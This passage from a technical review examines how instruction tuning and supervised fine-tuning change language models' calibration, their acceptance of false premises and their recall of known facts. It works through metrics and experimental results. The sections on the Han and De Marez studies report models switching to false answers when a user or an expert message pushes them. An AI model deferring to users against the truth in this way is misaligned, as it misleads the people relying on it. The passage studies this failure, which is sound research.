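Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, accₘ is the share of answers in bin m that are right, and confₘ is the average confidence of those answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 0.6 confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

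Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how confident the replies of Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, sounded, and corrected by hand the ratings they disagreed with. Of 1,014 replies, 868 sounded fully confident, but only 41.5 per cent of those were right. The figures for all the replies give an ECE of about 0.57.

The Brier score uses each answer separately:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. For the 200 answers above, the Brier score is 0.245. Lower is better for both measures.

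The two measures can rank models differently. The table keeps the same 200 answers but changes the confidence attached to them.

| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.245 |
| 0.65 for every answer | 0 | 0.2275 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.225 |

Overall, 65 per cent of the answers are right, so a model that always reports 0.65 has an ECE of zero. But a constant confidence does not help a user decide which answers to check. The model that reports 0.7 and 0.6 has a slightly better Brier score because it separates the more reliable group of answers from the less reliable one.

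ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right at 0.9 confidence and 80 of 100 right at 0.6 confidence. If the two groups are in separate bins, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.2 in each, so ECE is 0.2. If they share one wide bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so ECE is zero.

The Brier score changes with accuracy as well as calibration, which makes before-and-after comparisons harder to interpret. If a model is right on 70 per cent of questions and always reports a confidence of 0.7, its Brier score is 0.21. If it then loses some facts, is right on 50 per cent and always reports 0.5, the score rises to 0.25, even though the model is perfectly calibrated both times. A worse Brier score could therefore reflect lost knowledge rather than misplaced confidence, so it helps to report accuracy and ECE as well.

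Outsiders usually have to run these tests themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Why a calibrated model can still accept false premises

Calibration tests compare a model's confidence with its accuracy, so researchers normally leave out questions that have no right answer. A grader can mark an answer to "Who wrote 'Of Cannibals'?" right or wrong, but no title is a right answer to the question about Montaigne and photographs. Liu and colleagues, for instance, say that ECE can be calculated only on the answerable part of RefuNQ, because only those questions come with reference answers.

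If a model's ECE is calculated only on 200 sound questions, it could be zero even if the model also supplied a title for each of 100 nonexistent essays. The model's recall on those false premises would be zero.

A grader could include these false-premise questions and mark every title wrong. Accuracy would then be zero in every bin, and ECE would equal the model's average confidence. A model that gave each invented title 5 per cent confidence would have an ECE of 0.05 on these questions, despite accepting every false premise. The low confidence would help only if it were used, for example to replace unlikely titles with "I don't know". Even that would not fully solve the problem, because evidence from inside the models suggests that confidence often fails to distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

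Liu and colleagues also suggest replacing accuracy in the formula with the refusal rate. This gives a figure for unanswerable questions, but it measures how confidence relates to refusal, so it isn't comparable with ordinary ECE. A model could also show the opposite mismatch, correcting every false premise while still being badly overconfident on questions about birthdays.

### When abstentions count as correct

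Some factuality measures give a perfect score when a model declines to answer, which can make a cautious model look much more knowledgeable than it is. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B in several ways and asked each version to write biographies of 500 people. One of their measures, FActScore, is the average percentage of a biography's claims that the evidence supports, with a refusal counted as 100 per cent.

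The version with standard SFT refused 4 times and scored 34.1. Another version, trained on demonstrations stripped of facts the base model could not reliably recall, refused 252 times and scored 76.4. The refusals alone contributed about 50 points to that score (252/500). The share of claims that were supported rose by less, from 36.0 to 56.2 per cent, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561.

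The improvement was real, and Becker and colleagues found that nearly all the refusals concerned subjects on which the standard version had hallucinated. But a reader who saw only FActScore would think the model had become far better at writing biographies. To prevent this, they also report the number of refusals, the number of supported claims and the share of claims that were supported.

A reply counted as an abstention can still contain errors. Jung and Gonen checked 64 such replies to PhantomBench questions and found false or invented information in 17.2 per cent of them. The replies with errors declined to describe the invented thing but made mistakes about something related.

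### A sound before-and-after test

To measure the effect of SFT, a researcher should give the same questions to the base model and the version saved right after SFT, not to a finished assistant that has also had later training. Each false-premise question should be accompanied by direct questions about the relevant facts, as in the Montaigne check, and a closely matched question with a sound premise. Together, the answers show whether the model accepts more false premises, has lost the relevant facts, or has become more suspicious of every question. Measuring calibration requires another set of sound questions with known answers. The wording of the questions must also stay fixed. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites earlier work on health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when the user presupposed them more strongly.

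For a fair comparison, the base model also needs a prompt that leads it to answer as an assistant would. A plain "Question:" and "Answer:" layout may be enough, or the researcher can add a few example exchanges. These examples can change the result a great deal. Hu and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 to flag trick questions. Without examples, it flagged 98.5 per cent of the false premises but classified only 53.2 per cent of all questions correctly, barely better than chance. With two pairs of examples, the figures were 87.9 and 75.2 per cent respectively.

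A base model is more likely to accept false premises if every example in its prompt simply gives an answer, and more likely to correct them if some of the examples do. A careful test would give both kinds of prompt to the base model and the fine-tuned model. It would also run the fine-tuned model in its usual chat template to show how much of the difference between the models comes from the layout.

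Models choose tokens partly at random, so researchers should ask each question several times. It is best to average the replies to each question before comparing models, because ten replies to one question are still evidence about only one question. It also helps to look at changes on individual questions. Suppose a model corrects 57 of 100 false premises before SFT and 50 after. If it lost seven corrections and gained none, chance is an unlikely explanation, because seven random changes would all go the same way only about 1.6 per cent of the time. If it lost 20 and gained 13, the overall drop is the same, but random changes would produce a split at least that uneven about 30 per cent of the time.

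Every reply should stay in the results, including those that neither accept nor reject the premise. Suppose a base model corrects 35 of 100 false premises, accepts 35 and gives irrelevant replies to the other 30. Dropping the irrelevant replies would raise its correction rate from 35 to 50 per cent. A fine-tuned model that corrected 45 and accepted 55 would then appear worse than the base model, even though it corrected more premises.

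Liu and colleagues classified replies by searching for keywords that signal abstention, apology or denial, and found that the results agreed closely with human judgement. But keywords could be less reliable when a model's style changes. Yu and colleagues examined 50 forum comments that corrected a false presupposition and found that 32 per cent contained no obvious signal such as "not" or "actually". If a base model makes corrections in the style of a forum and SFT teaches it to begin with "I'm sorry, but", a keyword search could show an improvement when only the wording has changed.

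Many recent studies use another language model as the judge, and its accuracy varies. The judge in AbstentionBench agreed with human labels on 88 per cent of a sample. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel tested seven possible judges on 400 replies they had labelled by hand, and chose Llama 3.3 70B, which was 97.2 per cent accurate. Gemma 3 27B was 95.0 per cent accurate on replies from another Gemma model but only 73.5 per cent accurate on replies from a Llama model. A judge can therefore make two models appear to differ by making more mistakes on one of them. To rule this out, people should label a sample of replies from both the base and fine-tuned models, without knowing which model wrote each reply, and check the judge's accuracy separately for each model.

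## Comparisons of base models with their instruction-tuned versions

Some of the best-known evidence that later training can damage calibration comes from two plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4's base model and the finished assistant the same questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each plot compares the probability a model gave to the options A to D with how often those options were right. The base model was highly calibrated, and the assistant was significantly less so.

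OpenAI found that GPT-4's base model and the assistant did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams, so the assistant had not become less knowledgeable. It also did much better than the base model on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. But the assistant's training included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of whole answers guide the training, so we cannot tell from the MMLU plots how much of the damage came from supervised fine-tuning. MMLU also does not test false premises, though OpenAI separately warned that GPT-4 could be "overly gullible" about obviously false statements from users.

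### Overconfidence in six pairs of models

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, made a similar comparison with six pairs of open models, a smaller and a larger pair from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Each instruction-tuned model answered MMLU questions twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once in its own chat template. The table gives averages over the six pairs.

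| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain prompt | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

The paper reports that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 and Brier score by 6.5, though it writes these increases as "per cent". ECE roughly tripled.

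Most of the loss of calibration appeared with the plain prompt, so the chat template was not the main cause, though it added another 0.027 to ECE. The Brier score also got worse even though accuracy rose, so lost knowledge does not explain the change. With the plain prompt, ECE rose only from 0.057 to 0.080 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but from 0.062 to 0.384 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma. In all three families, calibration worsened more in the smaller model.

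These figures come from the probabilities the models computed. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence in each of the four options as a percentage. ECE then averaged 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models in their chat template, so the stated percentages were unreliable for both, and more so for the tuned models. Two other ways of asking led to the same conclusion.

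The researchers then showed each tuned model an answer, either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked. They call this "ownership bias" and found a smaller effect in GPT-5.2. Putting the answer in the user's message also reduced expected calibration error (ECE).

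This could matter when a user asks a model how sure it is about an essay title it invented. The model may overstate its confidence because the title is already in its own reply. Asking about the title in a new conversation might give a more realistic figure. However, the study used questions with correct answers, so it did not test whether this works for things that do not exist.

### SFT without the later stages

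Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, trained three base models with SFT alone and reported detailed results for two sets of demonstrations, OpenHermes and Tulu3Mixture. They tested the models on GlobalMMLU, which has MMLU questions in 42 languages, and on MMLU-ProX, which covers 29 languages and has up to ten options per question. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) on GlobalMMLU, with and without label smoothing.

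| Model | Base | OpenHermes | OpenHermes, smoothed | Tulu3Mixture | Tulu3Mixture, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.185 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.038 |

Without smoothing, ECE rose in all six cases, while accuracy improved by 1 to 5 percentage points. After SFT, the models became more confident but no more accurate on questions in Yoruba, a West African language that did not appear in the fine-tuning data.

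The results on MMLU-ProX were less consistent. ECE rose for Gemma and Llama, but for Mistral it fell from 0.150 to 0.132 with OpenHermes and 0.129 with Tulu3Mixture. SFT alone can therefore worsen calibration, but it does not always do so.

Huang and colleagues tentatively suggest that the results arise because fine-tuning makes the model's internal representations of prompts less varied. Earlier theoretical work indicates that a model needs varied representations to stay both accurate and well calibrated on data unlike its training data, and other research has found that fine-tuning reduces this variety.

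Label smoothing trains the model towards slightly less certain targets than the usual 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for the rest. With a smoothing rate β and a vocabulary of K tokens, the targets become

- (1 − β) + β/K for the demonstrated token
- β/K for each of the others.

Huang and colleagues used β = 0.1. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the demonstrated token would have a target probability just above 0.9, and each other token would have a target of one in a million. The loss is lowest when the model matches these targets, so training no longer pushes it towards complete certainty.

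Smoothing reduced ECE in all 12 combinations of model, fine-tuning data and test, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points. On GlobalMMLU, smoothing brought ECE close to the base model's level, and slightly below it for Gemma.

Smoothing is unlikely to solve the false-premise problem, though. It spreads the spare probability equally over all the other tokens, including nonsensical ones, and does not direct it towards "I don't know" or a correction. It also treats facts the model knows the same as facts it does not know.

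Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found less harm from SFT in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, which compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by preference training. They drew 50 replies to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and used the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence. The version with preference training was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

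Nakkiran and colleagues expected this because SFT keeps the base-training loss, which encourages calibration. Preference training uses a different objective that does not encourage it. Both this explanation and Huang and colleagues' could be right, since Nakkiran and colleagues' theory covers only questions similar to the training data, while Huang and colleagues' explanation concerns questions unlike the fine-tuning data. The choice of model may also matter, since Mistral's calibration changed least on GlobalMMLU.

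### False information in the user's turn

In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models accept what a user tells them, which calibration tests do not measure. They gave models multiple-choice questions, each with a paragraph arguing for a wrong option. One question was which state was the first in the United States. The correct answer is Delaware, but the paragraph argued for Virginia because English colonists founded Jamestown there in 1607.

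The researchers presented the paragraph in the same user message as the question, in a separate user message, or as something the assistant had written. They then measured how often the model chose the false answer, counting only questions it had answered correctly without the paragraph, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the errors. The table shows these percentages for questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Each cell lists the base model first, then the tuned one.

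| Model | Same message as the question | Separate user message | Assistant's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 46.9 → 67.1 | 52.3 → 77.3 | 66.4 → 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7 → 88.2 | 52.7 → 92.4 | 65.9 → 88.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.8 → 54.6 | 54.6 → 84.3 | 62.4 → 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.3 → 79.2 | 68.6 → 84.6 | 78.7 → 86.0 |

All four base models accepted the false answer most often when the paragraph came from the assistant. After instruction tuning, all except Qwen accepted the false answer most often when the paragraph came in a separate user message. Han and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts a model's reliance from the assistant's turn to the user's. Their conclusion fits the ranking of the three conditions better than the absolute rates, because only Llama 3 became less likely to follow the assistant's paragraph on these questions.

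The instructions to choose an answer based on the document probably account for some of the increase, since a model that had become better at following instructions would do worse on this test. Han and colleagues also told the models to use their own knowledge if the document seemed wrong. On Natural Questions, this reduced the rate of false answers by about 69 per cent for GPT-4o and 20 per cent for GPT-4o mini, in relative terms. It made little difference to the four open models, perhaps because they follow such instructions less strictly.

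False premises also appear in the user's turn, so if tuning makes a model give more weight to the user's text, it may also make the model more likely to accept them. But the evidence is indirect, because Han and colleagues supplied a persuasive paragraph and told the model to use it, while a premise is usually a few words with no supporting argument.

A study with shorter false claims found the opposite effect. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave models questions with one right and one wrong option, and added a message in favour of the wrong one. The message might state the user's belief, cite an expert, or offer a reward. They compared 23 base models with their tuned versions on questions that both answered correctly without the message. With it, the base models switched to the wrong answer 23.3 per cent of the time, and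 the tuned models 16.3 per cent.

The researchers also compared the models under whichever kind of message misled each one most. Instruction tuning made the model more resistant in 17 of the 23 pairs. The benefit depended on model size, as five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

De Marez and colleagues explain the results by separating two quantities. The first is the model's margin in favour of the true answer, calculated as

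margin = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer).

The second is how far the message reduces that margin. The model switches only if the reduction is larger than the original margin. For example, a base model with a margin of 2 would switch if the message reduced that margin by 3, but a tuned model with a margin of 12 would keep the right answer even if the message reduced its margin by 6.

In the study, tuning increased the margin by a median of 10.75. The messages also moved the tuned models further than the base models, but by a median of only 2.67. The tuned models therefore resisted mainly because they started out more certain of the truth. Greater certainty can make a model harder to mislead on facts it knows, even as it makes the model overconfident elsewhere. De Marez and colleagues warn that training to reduce overconfidence might weaken this protection, but they did not test this.

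Several differences between the two studies could explain their opposite results. Han and colleagues used a whole paragraph and told the models to rely on it, while De Marez and colleagues used a brief endorsement and gave no such instruction. Both studies stated the false claim openly, whereas a false-premise question takes it for granted, which may make the falsehood easier to miss.

### Direct comparisons on false-premise questions

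Very few studies have tested a base model and its tuned version on the same false-premise questions. In a 2023 study that did, Liu and colleagues gave UnknownBench to base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, and to Vicuna, which other developers made from Llama 2 using only SFT. The results for the 7-billion-parameter models are below. "Unanswerable" questions include both false premises and invented terms, and accuracy is measured only on real search queries.

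| Model | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 7.4% | 7.1% | 32.6% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 25.5% | 10.1% | 32.8% |
| Vicuna | 27.5% | 10.5% | 24.1% |
| Mistral, base | 7.7% | 6.2% | 30.4% |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 53.8% | 17.5% | 35.0% |

The tuned models refused far more of the unanswerable questions. The base models refused answerable and unanswerable questions at nearly the same rate, so their few refusals showed almost no ability to tell the two apart. The 13-billion-parameter Llama models followed the same pattern, with 7.1 per cent for the base model, 30.9 per cent for Chat and 32.9 per cent for Vicuna. On this evidence, instruction tuning makes models less likely to accept false premises, and the Vicuna results suggest that SFT can do this without further training.

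Despite the improvement, all the tuned models also refused more of the answerable questions, and the smaller Vicuna answered fewer questions correctly than its base model. It may have lost some facts, or it may have worded correct answers in ways that the automatic marking did not recognize. The 13-billion-parameter Vicuna did not have this drop in correct answers.

The comparison may also exaggerate the improvement. The keyword search for refusals may have favoured the tuned models, whose style is more apologetic. The researchers gave the base models an instruction to answer in one sentence, followed by the question and the word "Answer:", with no examples of a refusal or correction. This format strongly encourages a model to answer. The published averages combine the three parts of UnknownBench, so they do not give a separate figure for false premises.

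Liu and colleagues also measured how uncertain the Llama 2 models were about the first token of their reply. This uncertainty differed more between answerable and unanswerable questions in the base models than in the chat models. So although tuning made the models better at refusing in words, it made their first-token probabilities a weaker guide to which questions were unanswerable. Part of the difference may reflect style, since a chat model that opens most replies the same way will be fairly certain of its first token whatever the question.

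### Later training and the choice of prompt

Apart from the work on Vicuna and the experiments by Huang and Nakkiran, these comparisons use released models that have usually had more training after SFT, so one stage could hide the harm or benefit of another. For example, if SFT made a model accept ten more false premises in every hundred and later training made it accept 15 fewer, the released model would accept five fewer than its base version, even though SFT had made it worse.

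Developers rarely publish the versions between a base model and its final instruction-tuned release. Of the six model families that De Marez and colleagues tested, only OLMo 2 had base, SFT, preference-trained and final versions at matching sizes. Versions of its successor, Olmo 3, can also be compared stage by stage.

A base model's results also depend on its prompt. Nakkiran and colleagues put five worked examples in every prompt. The base models were well calibrated even on mathematics when the examples gave only a short answer, but were underconfident on mathematics when the examples included step-by-step reasoning. The estimated effect of tuning could therefore change with the base model's prompt, even if the tuned model stayed the same.

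In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) did their own fine-tuning of base models, which avoided the problem of later training. They compared SFT that updates all the weights with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. For each token in a tuned model's reply, they checked how likely the base model would have been to choose it. The replies differed from the base model's choices mainly at the start of sentences after LoRA, but throughout after full SFT.

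Full SFT also produced more hallucinations. When these models made a factual error, the wrong words had often appeared in demonstrations on a similar subject. For instance, a model trained on a demonstration about Francis Bacon's essay "Of Gardens" might later credit that title to Montaigne. LoRA caused much less of this. Ghosh and colleagues used ordinary open-ended requests, not false-premise questions, but their results show one way SFT could supply the words for an invented attribution.

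## Experiments that fine-tune on facts the model does not know

Comparisons of released models cannot isolate the effect of unknown facts, because outsiders rarely know which facts in the fine-tuning data were new to the base model. Researchers can isolate it by testing what the base model knows and then choosing the fine-tuning examples themselves. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They fine-tuned a model on true answers to factual questions, varied the share of answers it did not already know, and tested it on other questions.

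### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Gekhman and colleagues used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Before any fine-tuning, they put each question to the model in ten different prompts, each starting with four example questions and answers of the same kind. For each prompt they recorded the model's top answer, produced by always picking the most likely token, and 16 more answers drawn partly at random. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the facts into four categories.

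| Category | Test | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The top answer is right with every prompt | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | The top answer is right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | The top answer is never right, but a random one sometimes is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
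| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

For the question about Scott McGrew, the top answers included "film director" and "actor", and "journalist" appeared only among the random answers. Using a single prompt would have misclassified many such facts.

The unknown category seems reliable. When the researchers fine-tuned models on one category at a time, no model got more than 3.2 per cent of the unknown test questions right. They counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly, which could have understated what the model knew. But when they checked 100 answers that didn't match, 90 were wrong.

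Gekhman and colleagues decided against using invented facts. Training the model on the claim that Barack Obama was born in London, for example, might have contradicted a fact it had already learned rather than added a new one.

### Slow learning and lost facts

Every training set contained 6,142 questions, and only the share of unknown facts changed. No person, place or answer in the test questions appeared in the training set, so the model had to rely on facts it had learned before fine-tuning. About a third of the test questions were also about unknown facts, which kept all the scores low.

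The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training data), when the model could reproduce most of the known answers but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, deleting the unknown examples from the training set barely changed the test score. After 50 epochs, the model could reproduce every training answer, and the unknown examples lowered the test score substantially. Models trained only on the known examples lost little accuracy from the extra epochs.

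Gekhman and colleagues found that a simple linear formula described the test scores well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Accuracy is in per cent. K is the fraction of the whole training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. If half the training set is unknown, a model that has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones should score 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 ≈ 40.6 per cent. Once it has learned the unknown ones too, it should score about 36.4. In the experiment with this mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0 to 38.8 per cent, so the formula predicts nearly the right fall but puts both scores about 2.4 points too low.

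Accuracy fell much more when every training example was unknown. On highly known test questions, which the model could answer with any of the ten prompts before fine-tuning, it fell from 95.6 per cent at the best stopping point to 55.8 per cent after 50 epochs.

Training on "maybe known" facts gave the best overall score, 43.6 per cent against 40.5 for training only on highly known facts, because it helped the model answer other questions it was unsure of. Kaplan and colleagues later saw a related effect in a different model, where training only on highly known facts cut accuracy on weakly known ones from about 16 per cent to 4 or 5. A developer who removes unknown facts from the demonstrations should therefore probably keep the uncertain ones.

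Gekhman and colleagues also kept the unknown questions in the training set but replaced their answers with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, the resulting model answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Further training did not reduce that accuracy. Across all test questions, it answered about 36 per cent correctly and about 22 per cent incorrectly, compared with 43 and 57 per cent for the model trained on real answers. This is better for most purposes, but the model also declined some questions it could have answered correctly.

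Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training set, such as "Who is the author of [E]?" and "Who founded [E]?", where [E] stands for a name. The drop was up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 for the kinds in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general behaviour of producing answers with no basis in what it knows, but later experiments offer another explanation.

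### Two ways to protect known facts

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the design in 2026 with three open models. Most of their results come from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. They trained on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, left out facts in between, and held back other highly known facts for testing.

Accuracy on the held-out facts rose to 93 per cent in the first one or two epochs, while the model was learning how to answer this kind of question. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. With training on the known facts alone, held-out accuracy stayed high throughout, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the drop. Accuracy fell further on "maybe known" facts, from about 64 to 43 per cent. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters finished 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts.

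Kaplan and colleagues then looked for ways to prevent the loss. A language model consists mainly of attention layers, which pass information between the tokens in a text, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store many facts. The researchers trained one type of layer at a time and froze the other. The table shows the percentage of questions each version answered correctly.

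| Layers trained | Unknown training facts | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Attention only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| All, with known facts only | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

With only the attention layers trained, the model learned the task and kept its old facts, but it learned almost none of the new ones. It kept the old facts because it did not learn the new ones, and other ways of freezing weights gave a similar trade-off. In the two larger models, training all the attention weights still let them learn enough new facts to damage their recall of old ones. Preventing this required training only one of the four sets of weights within the attention layers.

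Freezing is no use to a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts. For that case, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalises the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself. They first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy. They then continued training on the full mixture with the loss

total loss = usual SFT loss + λ × difference from the copy

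The difference is between the probabilities that the model and the copy give to each possible next token, and λ, the weight of the penalty, was 1. Held-out accuracy ended at 90.8 per cent, about 2 points below its peak, and the model still learned 93.4 per cent of the unknown facts.

Methods that restrict changes to the weights worked less well than self-distillation. The best of them, LoRA, left held-out accuracy at 83.4 per cent. A small change in the weights can still alter the answer to a particular question, whereas self-distillation acts directly on the model's probabilities. Unlike label smoothing, self-distillation also preserves information from the earlier copy of the model about which other answers are plausible.

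Neither remedy is likely to teach a model to correct a false premise. The saved copy had learned only from questions with answers, so keeping the model close to it gives the model no practice in replying that something does not exist.

### Ordinary instruction data

Developers seldom fine-tune on thousands of bare facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. They scored the quality of its replies with AlpacaEval, in which another model compares each reply with a reference, and tested the Qwen model on highly known facts related to the Alpaca data.

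| Version | Replies preferred | Held-out facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

The reported 7.4-point drop in recall under standard SFT is measured from the model's peak of 86.9 per cent, reached after three epochs. Compared with its starting point, the model lost 2.6 points, or about six of the test's 229 questions. Standard SFT had improved recall at the peak, so a developer who stopped training then would have had no loss to repair.

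The Alpaca results therefore agree with the controlled experiment in direction, but they are weak evidence that ordinary instruction tuning removes many facts. They are stronger evidence for stopping training early, which Gekhman and colleagues had also recommended. Stopping early may be harder in practice, because when a developer trains on many tasks at once, each may have a different best stopping point.

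### Three explanations for the lost facts

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for the damage. The first is Schulman's imitation account, in which the model learns a habit of always answering. If that habit is the cause, unknown facts of any kind should do similar damage. The second is limited capacity, in which new facts push out old ones when the model runs short of room. The damage should then be widespread and grow with the number of new facts. The third is interference, in which learning about one name may alter how the model handles similar names. The damage should then fall mainly on facts that resemble the new ones.

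To separate these, the researchers taught the model which countries a set of invented places were in. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions, the countries and the number of facts were the same in both cases, and the model learned all the new facts in both.

With a million places that had realistic names, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With random identifiers instead of names, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand to a million facts. Replacing the real countries with invented ones made little difference, so the drop depended on the name in the question and hardly at all on the answer.

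These results are evidence against the limited-capacity explanation, because storing a million facts about identifiers also takes up capacity. They are also evidence against the simplest version of the imitation account, because both models were trained equally to answer questions about unknown places.

The researchers then varied the resemblance in four steps, with 10,000 facts at each step. They replaced one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of random identifiers, then measured the cosine similarity between the base model's internal representations of the invented places and those of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

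| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Fine-tuning on an invented place did more damage the more closely that place resembled a real city in the base model. Fine-tuning cannot have created this resemblance, because it was already there.

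A more selective version of the imitation account could still fit the results. A model might learn to guess a country when it sees a random identifier but treat real names as before, because the two look different. The habit might also spread more between names that look more alike, which would produce the same four-step pattern. However, Kaplan and colleagues have additional evidence for interference. The representations of real places moved about twice as far during training on name-like places as during training on identifiers, and self-distillation removed this extra movement along with most of the forgetting.

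### The associative-memory formula

Kaplan and colleagues explain why resemblance matters by treating the model's stored facts as an associative memory. Each subject has a key, a list of numbers representing it, which gives a score to each possible answer. All the facts share one store, and keys for similar places overlap. Milan's key should give Italy the highest score, but training that strengthens the link from Bergadena to Greece also raises Greece's score for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. If this happens often enough, Greece can overtake Italy and the model gives the wrong country.

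They summarise the risk as

P(forget) ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d)))

Here m is the margin by which the right answer originally led the next-best answer, η is the learning rate (the size of each training step), and d is the number of dimensions in a key. S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact. The function g is decreasing, so forgetting is less likely when m is large and more likely when S is large. Because the overlap is squared, doubling it raises S as much as teaching four times as many facts.

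The margin would help explain why less firmly known facts suffered more. Training only on identifiers does little damage in this model because they overlap little with real places. The formula may also explain why self-distillation works better than limits on the weights, since it directly resists changes in the scores of competing answers. In a further test, applying the penalty to just the 76 tokens that the earlier copy ranked most likely at each position was enough. A penalty on 76 random tokens gave no protection.

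Kaplan and colleagues describe the formula as qualitative, meaning that it predicts which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much. Even the predicted order can be wrong if one uses the similarities in the table above as the overlaps. S would be roughly 1,000,000 × 0.45² ≈ 200,000 for a million identifiers, and about 10,000 × 0.71² ≈ 5,000 for 10,000 name-like places. The identifiers should then have caused more forgetting, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. The measured similarities may include something that all the names share and that doesn't affect recall. The formula helps explain the effect, but forecasting with it would require a better measure of overlap.

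### Shared wording and neglected names

Similarity in how questions are worded may also matter. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, created 3,000 fictional people, such as Darreus Hsiao, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They first trained a base model on short biographies of about 2,000 of them, so they could be sure which facts it knew without inferring this from its answers. The other 1,000 people supplied the unknown facts.

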